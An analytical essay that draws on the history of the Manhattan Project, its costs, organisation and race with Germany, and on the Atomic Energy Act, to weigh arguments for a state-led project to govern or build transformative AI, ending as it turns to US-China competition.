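# Lessons from the Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Act for governing transformative AI

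## The bomb programme, the Atomic Energy Act and why they are compared with AI

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves commanded it from September 1942, building on three years of American research. In August 1945 the United States dropped two of the project's bombs on Japan. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, which transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress rewrote the law in 1954 to let private companies into nuclear power, and broke up the AEC in 1974.

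People now cite both the Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Act in arguments about artificial intelligence. Atomic energy was a dual-use technology, meaning it had both civilian and military uses, and a small number of officials, soldiers and scientists had to decide who would control it before anyone knew how valuable its peaceful uses would be. Many people expect AI to become transformative, meaning capable enough to change the economy, the military balance or political power as much as the largest past technologies did, and they think governments face a similar choice. Some of them want a new state project modelled on the wartime one. Others would rather copy the licensing agency that came later, and many critics would drop the comparison altogether.

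### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

The nucleus of an atom contains protons, whose number determines the element, and neutrons, whose number can vary. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which has 143. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. The uranium nuclei had split into two roughly equal pieces. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) explains that the products weighed less than the original nucleus because some of its mass had turned into energy, according to Einstein's equation E = mc². Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee from Nazism, calculated the energy with her nephew Otto Frisch,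 who named the process fission.

A single fission releases far too little energy to be useful. But a splitting uranium nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two, and each may split another nucleus. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out; at exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor; above 1 it grows. With k = 2, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and after eighty steps it reaches 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is the number of atoms in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. A small lump loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain the reaction, and the smallest amount that can sustain it is called the critical mass. The reaction in a bomb must also be fast. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that nuclei absorb slow neutrons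 more readily, but that a bomb relying on them would heat up and push its own uranium apart too early, and so fizzle. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. A bomb therefore needs fissile material, which in practice means uranium-235 or plutonium-239.

To get uranium-235, engineers must separate it from the uranium-238 around it. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so separation has to rely on their difference in weight, which is three neutrons. One method repeatedly pumps uranium in gas form through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. The plutonium route starts from the plentiful uranium-238. Inside a reactor, some of its nuclei capture a neutron and decay into neptunium and then plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified in February 1941. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can separate it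 chemically from the used uranium.

The United States took both routes at once, and they led to different bombs. In the uranium bomb, a gun fired one piece of uranium-235 into another. Impurities in plutonium would have set off such a device too soon, so the scientists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides until it goes critical. Either design requires one of these two scarce materials, which later gave inspectors something physical to count.

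### An outline of dates

Most of the dates before 1947 follow the chronology that Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, compiled for the US Department of Energy.

- December 1938: Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin.
- 2 August 1939: Albert Einstein, with the physicist Leo Szilard, writes to President Franklin Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" may be possible and that Germany may be pursuing them.
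- June to September 1942: Roosevelt gives the Army the job of building the plants, and Groves takes command on 17 September.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: American bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They killed more than 200,000 people by the end of the year, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*
- 1 August 1946: President Harry Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act. The AEC takes over on 1 January 1947.
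- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first bomb, ending an American monopoly of four years.
- 1954: A new Atomic Energy Act makes commercial nuclear power possible. It tells the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety, as the NRC's *Our History* recounts.
- 11 October 1974: President Gerald Ford signs the law that splits the AEC. Its regulatory half becomes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opens on 19 January 1975, and its other half, as Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, relate, later goes into the Department of Energy.

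The Soviet test surprised the public more than it should have. Truman (1949) announced it in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, where he quoted his own remarks from nearly four years earlier that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign research could catch up.

### AI in late 2026, and who compares it with the bomb

No private company led atomic research in the 1940s the way private companies lead AI now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using a dataset of notable models maintained by the research group Epoch AI, attributes 87 of the 95 released in 2025 to industry alone and one to academia. OpenAI made 19 of them, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. These frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, also sell access to the public as they go, whereas the public first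 heard of the atomic bomb after it had destroyed a city. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported, and it has since given a figure of 1.2 billion a week. That count may include some people twice because one person can have several accounts or devices, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

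*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes how quickly the comparison with atomic energy spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within months, leading AI scientists had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 to promote and inspect civilian nuclear work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI. More recently, the Trump White House has linked its Genesis Mission for AI directly to the Manhattan Project. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people who think a superintelligent AI might destroy civilisation keep working on one, and finds that the bomb scientists gave much the same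 reasons for their work.

The analogy also has critics. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The historian Adam Tooze objects that the analogy is too comfortable. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people reach for history when they are uncertain and settle on a story that ends well, such as the nuclear arms race, which was managed. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026), he adds that AI grew out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, for which the bomb offers no precedent. Tooze's first point seems fair against speeches that invoke Los Alamos as a promise of success. It has less force against people who study the period closely, because much of what they find there is failure.

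### What researchers do with the atomic case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars use this history. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for works in English, then searched their reference lists for more. The review includes works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, defined broadly enough to include Cold War strategy. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing international law to cover particular uses of AI. This left 43 works.

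These rules bias the sample because they exclude, for example, someone who dismisses the analogy in a newspaper column without working through any of the history. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the atomic case than of whether they should use it.

Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas:

- the early development and governance of transformative technologies, where the usual period of study runs from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control;
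- international security and strategy, including races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and the favourite target;
- domestic safety regulation, which looks to the NRC, to nuclear liability law and to the reporting of accidents.

The last of these is fairly new, and Hatz finds it the most optimistic about borrowing rules that already work. The literature has changed as AI has developed. Early studies focused on the 1940s, when the bomb was still a prospect, while later ones more often discuss treaties, inspections and regulators. Hatz wonders whether the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

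Hatz's central claim is that the atomic case has three uses, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. First, it supplies concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would perish. Hendrycks and colleagues rework this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening the infrastructure it would need. Second, it supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control, and several authors conclude that a rival will not sign an agreement that locks in somebody else's lead. Third, it widens the range of policies people consider. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt during the war, which makes it harder to dismiss equally radical proposals for AI as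 unserious.

This is a good answer to critics who think that a list of differences settles the matter, though it works better for concepts than for warnings. A concept can be useful even where it fits badly, because we can see what is new by looking at where it doesn't fit. A warning is useful only if similar causes are present. If the 1946 plan failed because of the particular quarrel between Washington and Moscow, we can learn little from it about a case without that quarrel. As for imagination, the fact that statesmen once took an idea seriously is not evidence that it would have worked.

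### The differences, and the problem of a single case

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers 1943 to 1951 and gives the fullest list of ways the atomic case is a poor guide to AI.

| | Atomic technology in its early years | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States, which controlled and funded the work | Mainly private companies, likely to press on whatever governments do |
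| Openness | Closely guarded, though the basic science was known | More international, widely held and public |
| Economic role | Unclear value, few sites | Already a major technology, with lower barriers to entry |
| Visibility of the danger | Easy to grasp | Accident risks subtler and more dependent on theory |
| Safety | Bombs and power plants do not adapt | Complex adaptive systems, so accidents are probably harder to manage |
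| Verification | One state can detect another's tests and missile deployments, and the supply chain is easier to control | Harder on both counts |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can strike back after any attack | No obvious plateau |

They add that the setting differed from today's. The bomb arrived at the end of a catastrophic war, and the world had seen what it did to two cities. The powers that negotiated over it had just been allies, but they had incompatible political and economic systems and knew less about each other than the great powers do now.

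One row of the table is now dated. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are the least transparent, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

Klyman and Piliero see another difference between nuclear technology and AI. They argue that a hard line separates peaceful nuclear work from bomb-making, because a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to weapons grade, whereas the same AI system might help design a medicine or a nerve poison. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes that the nuclear line is so clear. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich observes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where the line lay, and that states had to negotiate it. The physics makes some activities more suspicious than others, but it did not remove the need to negotiate.

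Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the early atomic age is, to some extent, a single observation (n = 1). One large shock at the wrong moment might have changed the course of events, so the outcome alone proves little. They respond by examining how officials took in information, formed beliefs and made strategy, since the episode contains many instances of each. They concede that historians know the American side far better than the Soviet one.

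The problem is less severe for building the bomb than for controlling it. Ord calls the effort to build it something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried and one can compare how they fared. But the attempts were not independent. The British told the Americans that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons, and Soviet spies drew on the work of both.

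## How the wartime project was organised and paid for

Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter in October 1939 by setting up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Ord calls the committee badly run and short of resources, and a British committee code-named MAUD soon overtook it on theory. MAUD's July 1941 report set out the British findings about fast neutrons and concluded that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb. The British sent a copy to Washington and heard nothing back. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew over to find out why, and discovered that Briggs had filed the report without showing it to the American scientists.

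Oliphant went around Lyman Briggs, the head of the American Uranium Committee, and described the British results to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. Both men pressed for a bigger effort. Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first.

Even then, the serious commitment took another year. Ord dates it from September 1942, when Groves took command and the project received a top priority rating for supplies. Wartime factories filled orders for scarce materials in order of priority, so money alone could not get a plant built quickly. The US programme spent $15 million in the three years before that month and about $1.8 billion in the three years after it, more than a hundred times as much.

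### State plants, private operators

Groves, an Army engineer, hired companies to do the work, as Army engineers usually did for large construction jobs. Private contractors built and ran most of the project, while the government owned the land, the plants and everything the plants produced. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Union Carbide ran the porous-barrier (gaseous diffusion) plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos.

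The contracts generally paid a company's costs plus a fee agreed in advance. A contractor therefore earned nothing extra by spending more, but it also carried very little risk. The Army probably could not have hired anyone otherwise, since no sensible firm would quote a fixed price for a kind of factory that had never existed.

DuPont took a fee of one dollar because its directors wanted to avoid more criticism for profiting from war. Senate investigators in the 1930s had looked into the company's profits from munitions in the First World War, and critics had called its owners "merchants of death". The company also gave up any claim to patents from the work and planned to leave the field when the war ended. The government generally took ownership of what its contractors and scientists invented, and it filed patent applications in secret. Ord doubts that patents shaped events much. Szilard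 had assigned his own patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty in 1936, and this did not change what any country did.

The Manhattan Project combined public ownership with private management, though people who argue over whether the state or private companies should build transformative AI sometimes cite it as the pure state option. That combination would be harder to arrange now. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar, but it was contributing engineering skill to somebody else's idea and had a profitable business to go back to. Frontier developers already own their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to go back to, so they would probably not accept similar terms.

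### Where the money and the people went

Ord puts the cost of the US programme at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, including $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews. About half of it was spent in 1944, when spending peaked at roughly 0.4 percent of GDP. This was a lot for a weapon that might not have worked, but it equalled only about nine days of American war spending. The United States spent nearly three times as much on military clothing.

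| Part of the programme | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium separation) | 60% |
| – gaseous diffusion plant | 26% |
| – electromagnetic plant | 24% |
| – everything else at Oak Ridge | 10% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and training | 4% |
| Special materials, heavy water and overhead | 8% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 80% of the project's spending, and Los Alamos, where popular accounts tend to be set, for 4%. About two thirds of all the money went on construction. The workforce was divided in a similar way. At the peak in June 1944, contractors employed a little over 125,000 people, or almost one American in a thousand, not counting several thousand soldiers. Working conditions were bad and people kept leaving, so perhaps 500,000 worked on the project at some point.

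### Paying for several methods at once

The project's managers funded the uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time, and within the uranium programme they funded several ways of separating the isotopes. According to Ord, they did this because they had less time to spare than money, and they wanted a bomb before Germany had one and before the war ended by other means.

Funding several methods at once works like insurance. If two independent methods each have an even chance of working in time, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. With three methods it is 87.5 percent. The gain is smaller if the methods share a weakness, and a programme that is short of money may leave every method underfunded if it tries to support them all.

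The policy had an unplanned benefit. Late in the war the engineers realised that the separation methods worked best at different stages of enrichment, so they joined them in series instead of treating them as rivals. Thermal diffusion, which uses a difference in temperature to separate the isotopes, could never have produced bomb-grade uranium by itself, but it was an efficient first step. The uranium route still cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. But the plutonium route depended on implosion, which was so difficult that Ord suspects the Americans might have abandoned plutonium if they had known earlier that implosion would be necessary.

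Ord also finds it remarkable that the two kinds of bomb were ready within three days of each other, and gives much of the credit to good scheduling. But three days is the gap between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which is a poor measure of when each kind was ready. A plutonium device had already exploded in New Mexico on 16 July, and the Army brought the second raid forward because of the weather.

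The Americans made one clear mistake in giving up on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier isotope moves outwards. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and they proved about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. The wartime engineers had settled on a basic design too early and kept adjusting it when they should have started again. A project that funds many methods still needs each team to keep questioning its own.

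The uranium bomb cost far more than predicted. The MAUD report estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. MAUD put the running cost at $1.4 million per bomb, while Ord calculates about $97 million. Part of the difference in running cost arises because the Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times as much uranium-235 as MAUD had assumed, but even per kilogram the estimate was too low by a factor of more than ten.

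Later cost estimates were better but still too low. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime science for Roosevelt, told the president that the bomb might cost $400 million. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) puts the final cost at about $2 billion, five times as much. The scientists had almost no idea what the factories would cost, though they had a fair idea of what the bomb would do. It is impossible to know whether Roosevelt would have gone ahead in 1941 if he had known the true cost.

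### The same share of the economy today

A project on this scale would have cost about $122 billion a year in mid-2025, or 0.4 percent of American GDP, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). That implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP in current dollars was growing at an annual rate of 6.2 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If it had grown at that pace since mid-2025, it would now be just under $33 trillion, and 0.4 percent of it would be about $130 billion.

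Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to the running tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). As a share of GDP, this is about five and a half times what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year. The whole project cost about 0.75 percent of one year's GDP, equivalent to about $245 billion today. At their expected 2026 rate, the four companies spend that much in about four months.

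The comparison somewhat overstates spending on AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, some of the money goes abroad, and many of the data centres serve customers who are not training frontier models. But even half of the spending would be more than two and a half times the wartime peak. The boom may also last much longer. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American AI construction could average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took.

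Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, found in the company's stock market filing that it had committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. As a share of GDP, this is more than three and a half times the cost of the whole bomb programme. However, the commitment covers future years, so it is not comparable with an annual total. Spread evenly over seven years, an arbitrary period, it would be about $128 billion a year, which is roughly the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending as a share of GDP. Adding it to the four companies' spending could count some spending twice, because Anthropic may be renting data centres that those companies are building.

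An AI project costing roughly $80 billion a year has turned out to be within private means, which removes one of the simplest arguments for a state project, that only a government could afford it. As recently as 2020, Levin and Maas judged an effort of roughly that size to be effectively beyond private means. Their paper, *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, considered when a Manhattan-scale push might produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a human in every cognitive domain, and put 0.4 percent of GDP at about $80 billion a year.

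At least for now, AI companies are shorter of computing capacity than of money. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that the company still had more demand than it could supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), and Microsoft cut its spending forecast because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice and at high prices.

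A government could do two things about this that a company cannot. First, it could pool existing computing power, most of which, Epoch AI finds, is not used by the leading AI laboratories. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American compute, the chips and data centres for training and running models, under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much, and would bring forward the growth in the size of training runs by about a year. Second, it could have its orders filled first, as Groves did. Berg and Ho suggest that Washington could use the Defense Production Act, which gives government orders priority, to get power stations built sooner. The Act would probably help less with chips, because an American priority rating does not bind a factory in Taiwan and most of the investment in data centres goes on imports, as Furman (2026) notes in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*.

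State money could still matter if private money ran out. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the five largest builders to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, which would leave them dependent on lenders. Alphabet lost almost 13 percent of its market value in one day in October after its results disappointed investors. Groves had no shareholders and could keep paying for a plant that did not yet work. A government might also pay for research that no customer will buy, though that would take far less than 0.4 percent of GDP.

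### Did central direction cause the success?

Many people conclude from the change between 1941 and 1943 that the bomb was built because a strong manager replaced a weak, indecisive committee. There is some truth in this. Ord describes Groves as an amazingly quick and effective administrator and treats his appointment as a major turning point.

The Uranium Committee was also a form of central direction. It was the government's own body for the subject, and because everything went through it, one official could hold up the most important report of the period by filing it away. A foreigner ended the delay by going around the proper channels. Centralisation seems to have magnified the strengths or weaknesses of whoever was in charge. That is as much a reason for caution as for enthusiasm, since nobody can guarantee a leader as capable as Groves.

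The timing does not isolate Groves's effect either. Between Oliphant's visit and Groves's appointment, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States entered the war. American scientists had also absorbed the British results and learned that plutonium would fission. Any of these might have led to more funding under a different manager. The state also directed the work in other countries, none of which built a bomb before the war ended. Germany was capable of a large central project, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. State direction was clearly not enough to produce a bomb, but it is harder to say whether it was necessary, because no private company tried to build one.

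At least four other conditions helped. The first was that the theory was advanced enough to guide the work. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew what to buy. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that different teams could tackle at the same time. Levin and Maas call the extent to which a problem can be divided this way its "surface area", and argue that money speeds up research only when that area is large. As an example of misjudging this, they cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of something like general intelligence, with only a primitive idea of what that would require.

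In 2020 they took the modest budgets of AI companies as a sign that nobody yet had such a roadmap, since wealthy investors would otherwise have been spending far more. By the same reasoning, today's large budgets suggest that somebody now has one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies also build data centres to serve existing customers. Still, anyone who says that AI is too immature for large sums to speed it up has to explain why so many investors disagree.

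More money could not have solved the shortage of scientists. Scientific work made up only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, yet Ord doubts that any country could have found many more first-rate physicists before the war ended. The United States had an unusually large number, partly because Hitler had driven so many out of Europe. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part. A few were close to irreplaceable, and Ord thinks implosion would probably have come too late without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Today's leading AI researchers are spread across competing companies. A state project would have to attract them or take over their employers, and a large budget would not guarantee that it could do either.

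The project also had an unusually definite goal, a bomb that would explode, and the test in July 1945 left no doubt at Los Alamos that the design worked. With such a clear goal, managers could divide the labour among people who did not know what they were making, and judge each plant by the grams of material it delivered. A project to build transformative AI would have no such target. Developers release a better model every few months, and experts disagree about which one, if any, will count as transformative.

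The last condition was the war, which allowed the government to move families off their land, take scarce materials ahead of other users and spend without a public vote. Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the budget before an appropriations committee, so the early money came from funds at the president's discretion. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House, but backed down. A peacetime project would have to do without most of these powers or persuade Congress to grant them. Of the four conditions, AI today has perhaps the first, and the second only in scattered form.

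### Wellerstein on "a new Manhattan Project"

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, noticed in 2013 that somebody seemed to call for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes including cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell, by which time it meant little more than a large government investment. He objects that this usage leaves out almost everything distinctive about the original, above all its secrecy, since security officers would have silenced anyone who campaigned for it.

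Wellerstein's complaint about cost is his least convincing. The project cost five times what Bush had guessed, but a fixed budget would have forced its managers to choose between uranium and plutonium in 1943, when they did not know enough to choose well. Tolerating overruns was much the same thing as pursuing several methods in parallel. Wellerstein does show that someone outside the project should have been able to ask whether the extra money was worth it, and that hardly anyone could.

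He allows one exception, writing that a threat as serious as the feared Nazi atomic bomb might justify another Manhattan Project. Supporters of a state AI project can reply that they face such a threat, so his essay does not refute them. In answering it, though, they need to say which parts of the original project they want. A government could copy the priority ratings and the contractor-run plants without also excluding Congress.

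The part of his argument most relevant to AI is that the project's purpose changed. The Americans began the work because they feared Germany would build a bomb first and wanted a deterrent. During construction of the plants, the people in charge came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy on the bomb, and when scientists in Chicago tried to discuss the change near the end of the war, nobody in power took them seriously.

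## The race with Germany and the decision not to stop

The idea of building a bomb to deter Germany came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at Birmingham. In early 1940 they calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb, and wrote a secret memorandum for the British government. They argued that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon. If Germany had it, or was going to have it, "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb", so Britain should start at once even if it never meant to attack with one. In a later account that Ord quotes, Frisch explained that they did not keep quiet because Britain was at war, the idea was fairly obvious, and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

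The letter that Einstein and Szilard had sent Roosevelt in August 1939 was more modest than its reputation. It asked him to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help them find money for experiments. It offered two pieces of evidence about Germany, neither of which showed that Germany had decided to build a bomb. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German diplomat, worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

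A counter-threat is worth having only if there is a threat or may soon be one, so anyone who accepted this reasoning needed to keep track of what Germany was doing.

### What Germany was doing

Germany started early. Its officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, and the war office set up a project immediately afterwards. By July 1940 its physicists had worked out that what we now call plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 they showed that an experimental reactor produced more neutrons than they put in, three months before the Americans did.

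They got little further, and no German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Very pure graphite works well, but the Germans measured its properties wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out. The British made the same mistake until the Americans corrected them, but the Germans had no such help and had to rely on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also stacked their uranium in layers, although a lattice of separate lumps works better, and didn't try a lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops reached them.

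By then Germany had long since given up on a wartime bomb. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, discussed the prospects with the physicists, who thought a bomb would take three or four years. That was too late to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and raw materials. Research continued on a small scale, but Germany never tried to build the factories a bomb would require. Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, later recognised that he and his colleagues could have used the neutron result of April 1942 to argue for expanding the work, but had not.

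Groves took command of the Manhattan Project three months after Speer's meeting. The United States therefore did about 99 percent of its wartime spending on the bomb after Germany, the only rival it feared, had dropped out of the race.

### What the Allies knew, and when

Although Britain and the United States feared a German bomb, neither seems to have spied much on the German programme until late in the war. Ord finds this surprising, especially as the Allies went to such trouble to sabotage the plant in Norway.

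Ignorance of Germany's progress also led scientists to study radioactive poisons as weapons. After the first American reactor started up in December 1942, they realised that an enemy could use the radioactive material from a reactor as a poison, and feared that Germany might have had a reactor for years. By mid-1943 some of the leading physicists were worried enough to study such weapons themselves. They worked out which isotopes would be easy to make and would lodge in human organs, and how best to spread them. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to use such weapons.

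In late 1943 Groves helped set up an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, which followed the Allied armies through Italy and later France. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg after the Allies took the city in November 1944 and found papers belonging to Weizsäcker, whom Einstein's letter had mentioned. The papers convinced him that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer that the United States would now not have to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

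Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British, asked to leave after hearing towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project. He seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. In a 1985 account, he gave several reasons why others had stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists put off arguing about the bomb's use until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers.

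The planners had already turned to Japan. In May 1943 the committee that set the project's military policy favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". The news from Strasbourg removed the original reason for the project but did not affect the plans to use the bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and work continued at full speed for the ten weeks until the July test.

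By 1945 the money already spent was another reason to continue. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason for dropping the bomb, and it was just as bad a reason for finishing it.

### Was the race a mistake?

The harshest reading of this history is that the scientists raced against nobody and made the world more dangerous. Germany was not making a serious attempt after 1942, so the American effort deterred no one. Its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. A peacetime Congress would hardly have spent so much on an unproven idea, and the Soviet Union later relied heavily on stolen American work. If the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in March 1953, the great powers might have had a better chance of agreeing on controls. Einstein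 said after the war that he "would have done nothing" had he known Germany would fail.

The decade is a guess, since the Cold War might have led to its own crash programme and British scientists already believed by 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Einstein also took too much of the blame, because his letter led only to Briggs's slow committee.

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is a second case. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, a panel advising President Eisenhower warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Air Force and CIA forecast up to several hundred Soviet missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground, and the United States hurried to build its own. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, later wrote that a secret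 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four. The United States had about forty, and it did not slow its buildup after learning of the Soviet total.

The two errors had different causes. The Allies had hardly looked at Germany in 1942, whereas many people were studying Soviet missiles. But the Air Force, which stood to receive the new American missiles, was among those making the high forecasts, and doubters in the Army and Navy had little influence.

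Ord, who considers only the German case, thinks it was reasonable to race so that Hitler would not have the only atomic bombs. Germany had committed itself early and had the industry to go further. He considers the threat serious even in hindsight, although Germany had driven out many of the scientists it needed, including half of the nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933. He concedes that signs of American work slightly hurried the German programme.

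These two views share most of their facts but differ in the standard for judging the decision. Someone who calls the race a mistake can still accept that the scientists of 1939 acted sensibly on what they knew. Let *p* be the chance that a rival will get the bomb, *D* the harm that racing prevents if so, and *A* the harm of bringing the weapon forward. Racing is justified if *pD* is greater than *A*. If we judge by the outcome, *p* was zero and racing only did harm, but if we judge by what people could know in 1941, *p* was substantial and *D*, the harm of a Nazi monopoly, was enormous.

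Ord's standard is the fairer way to judge people, since nobody can act on facts they have no way of learning. But *p* changes as evidence comes in, and the standard also covers evidence that people could have looked for but didn't. It justifies starting in 1941 but doesn't excuse the failure to look harder at Germany in 1942 and 1943, and it gives the German threat almost no weight after Strasbourg. Ord notes, however, that better intelligence before 1942 would probably have hurried the Americans, because Germany was then still trying.

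### The gap between American and Chinese models

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. The feared rival is now China rather than Germany. China's progress is easier to check in one respect, because Chinese companies release their models and anyone can test them.

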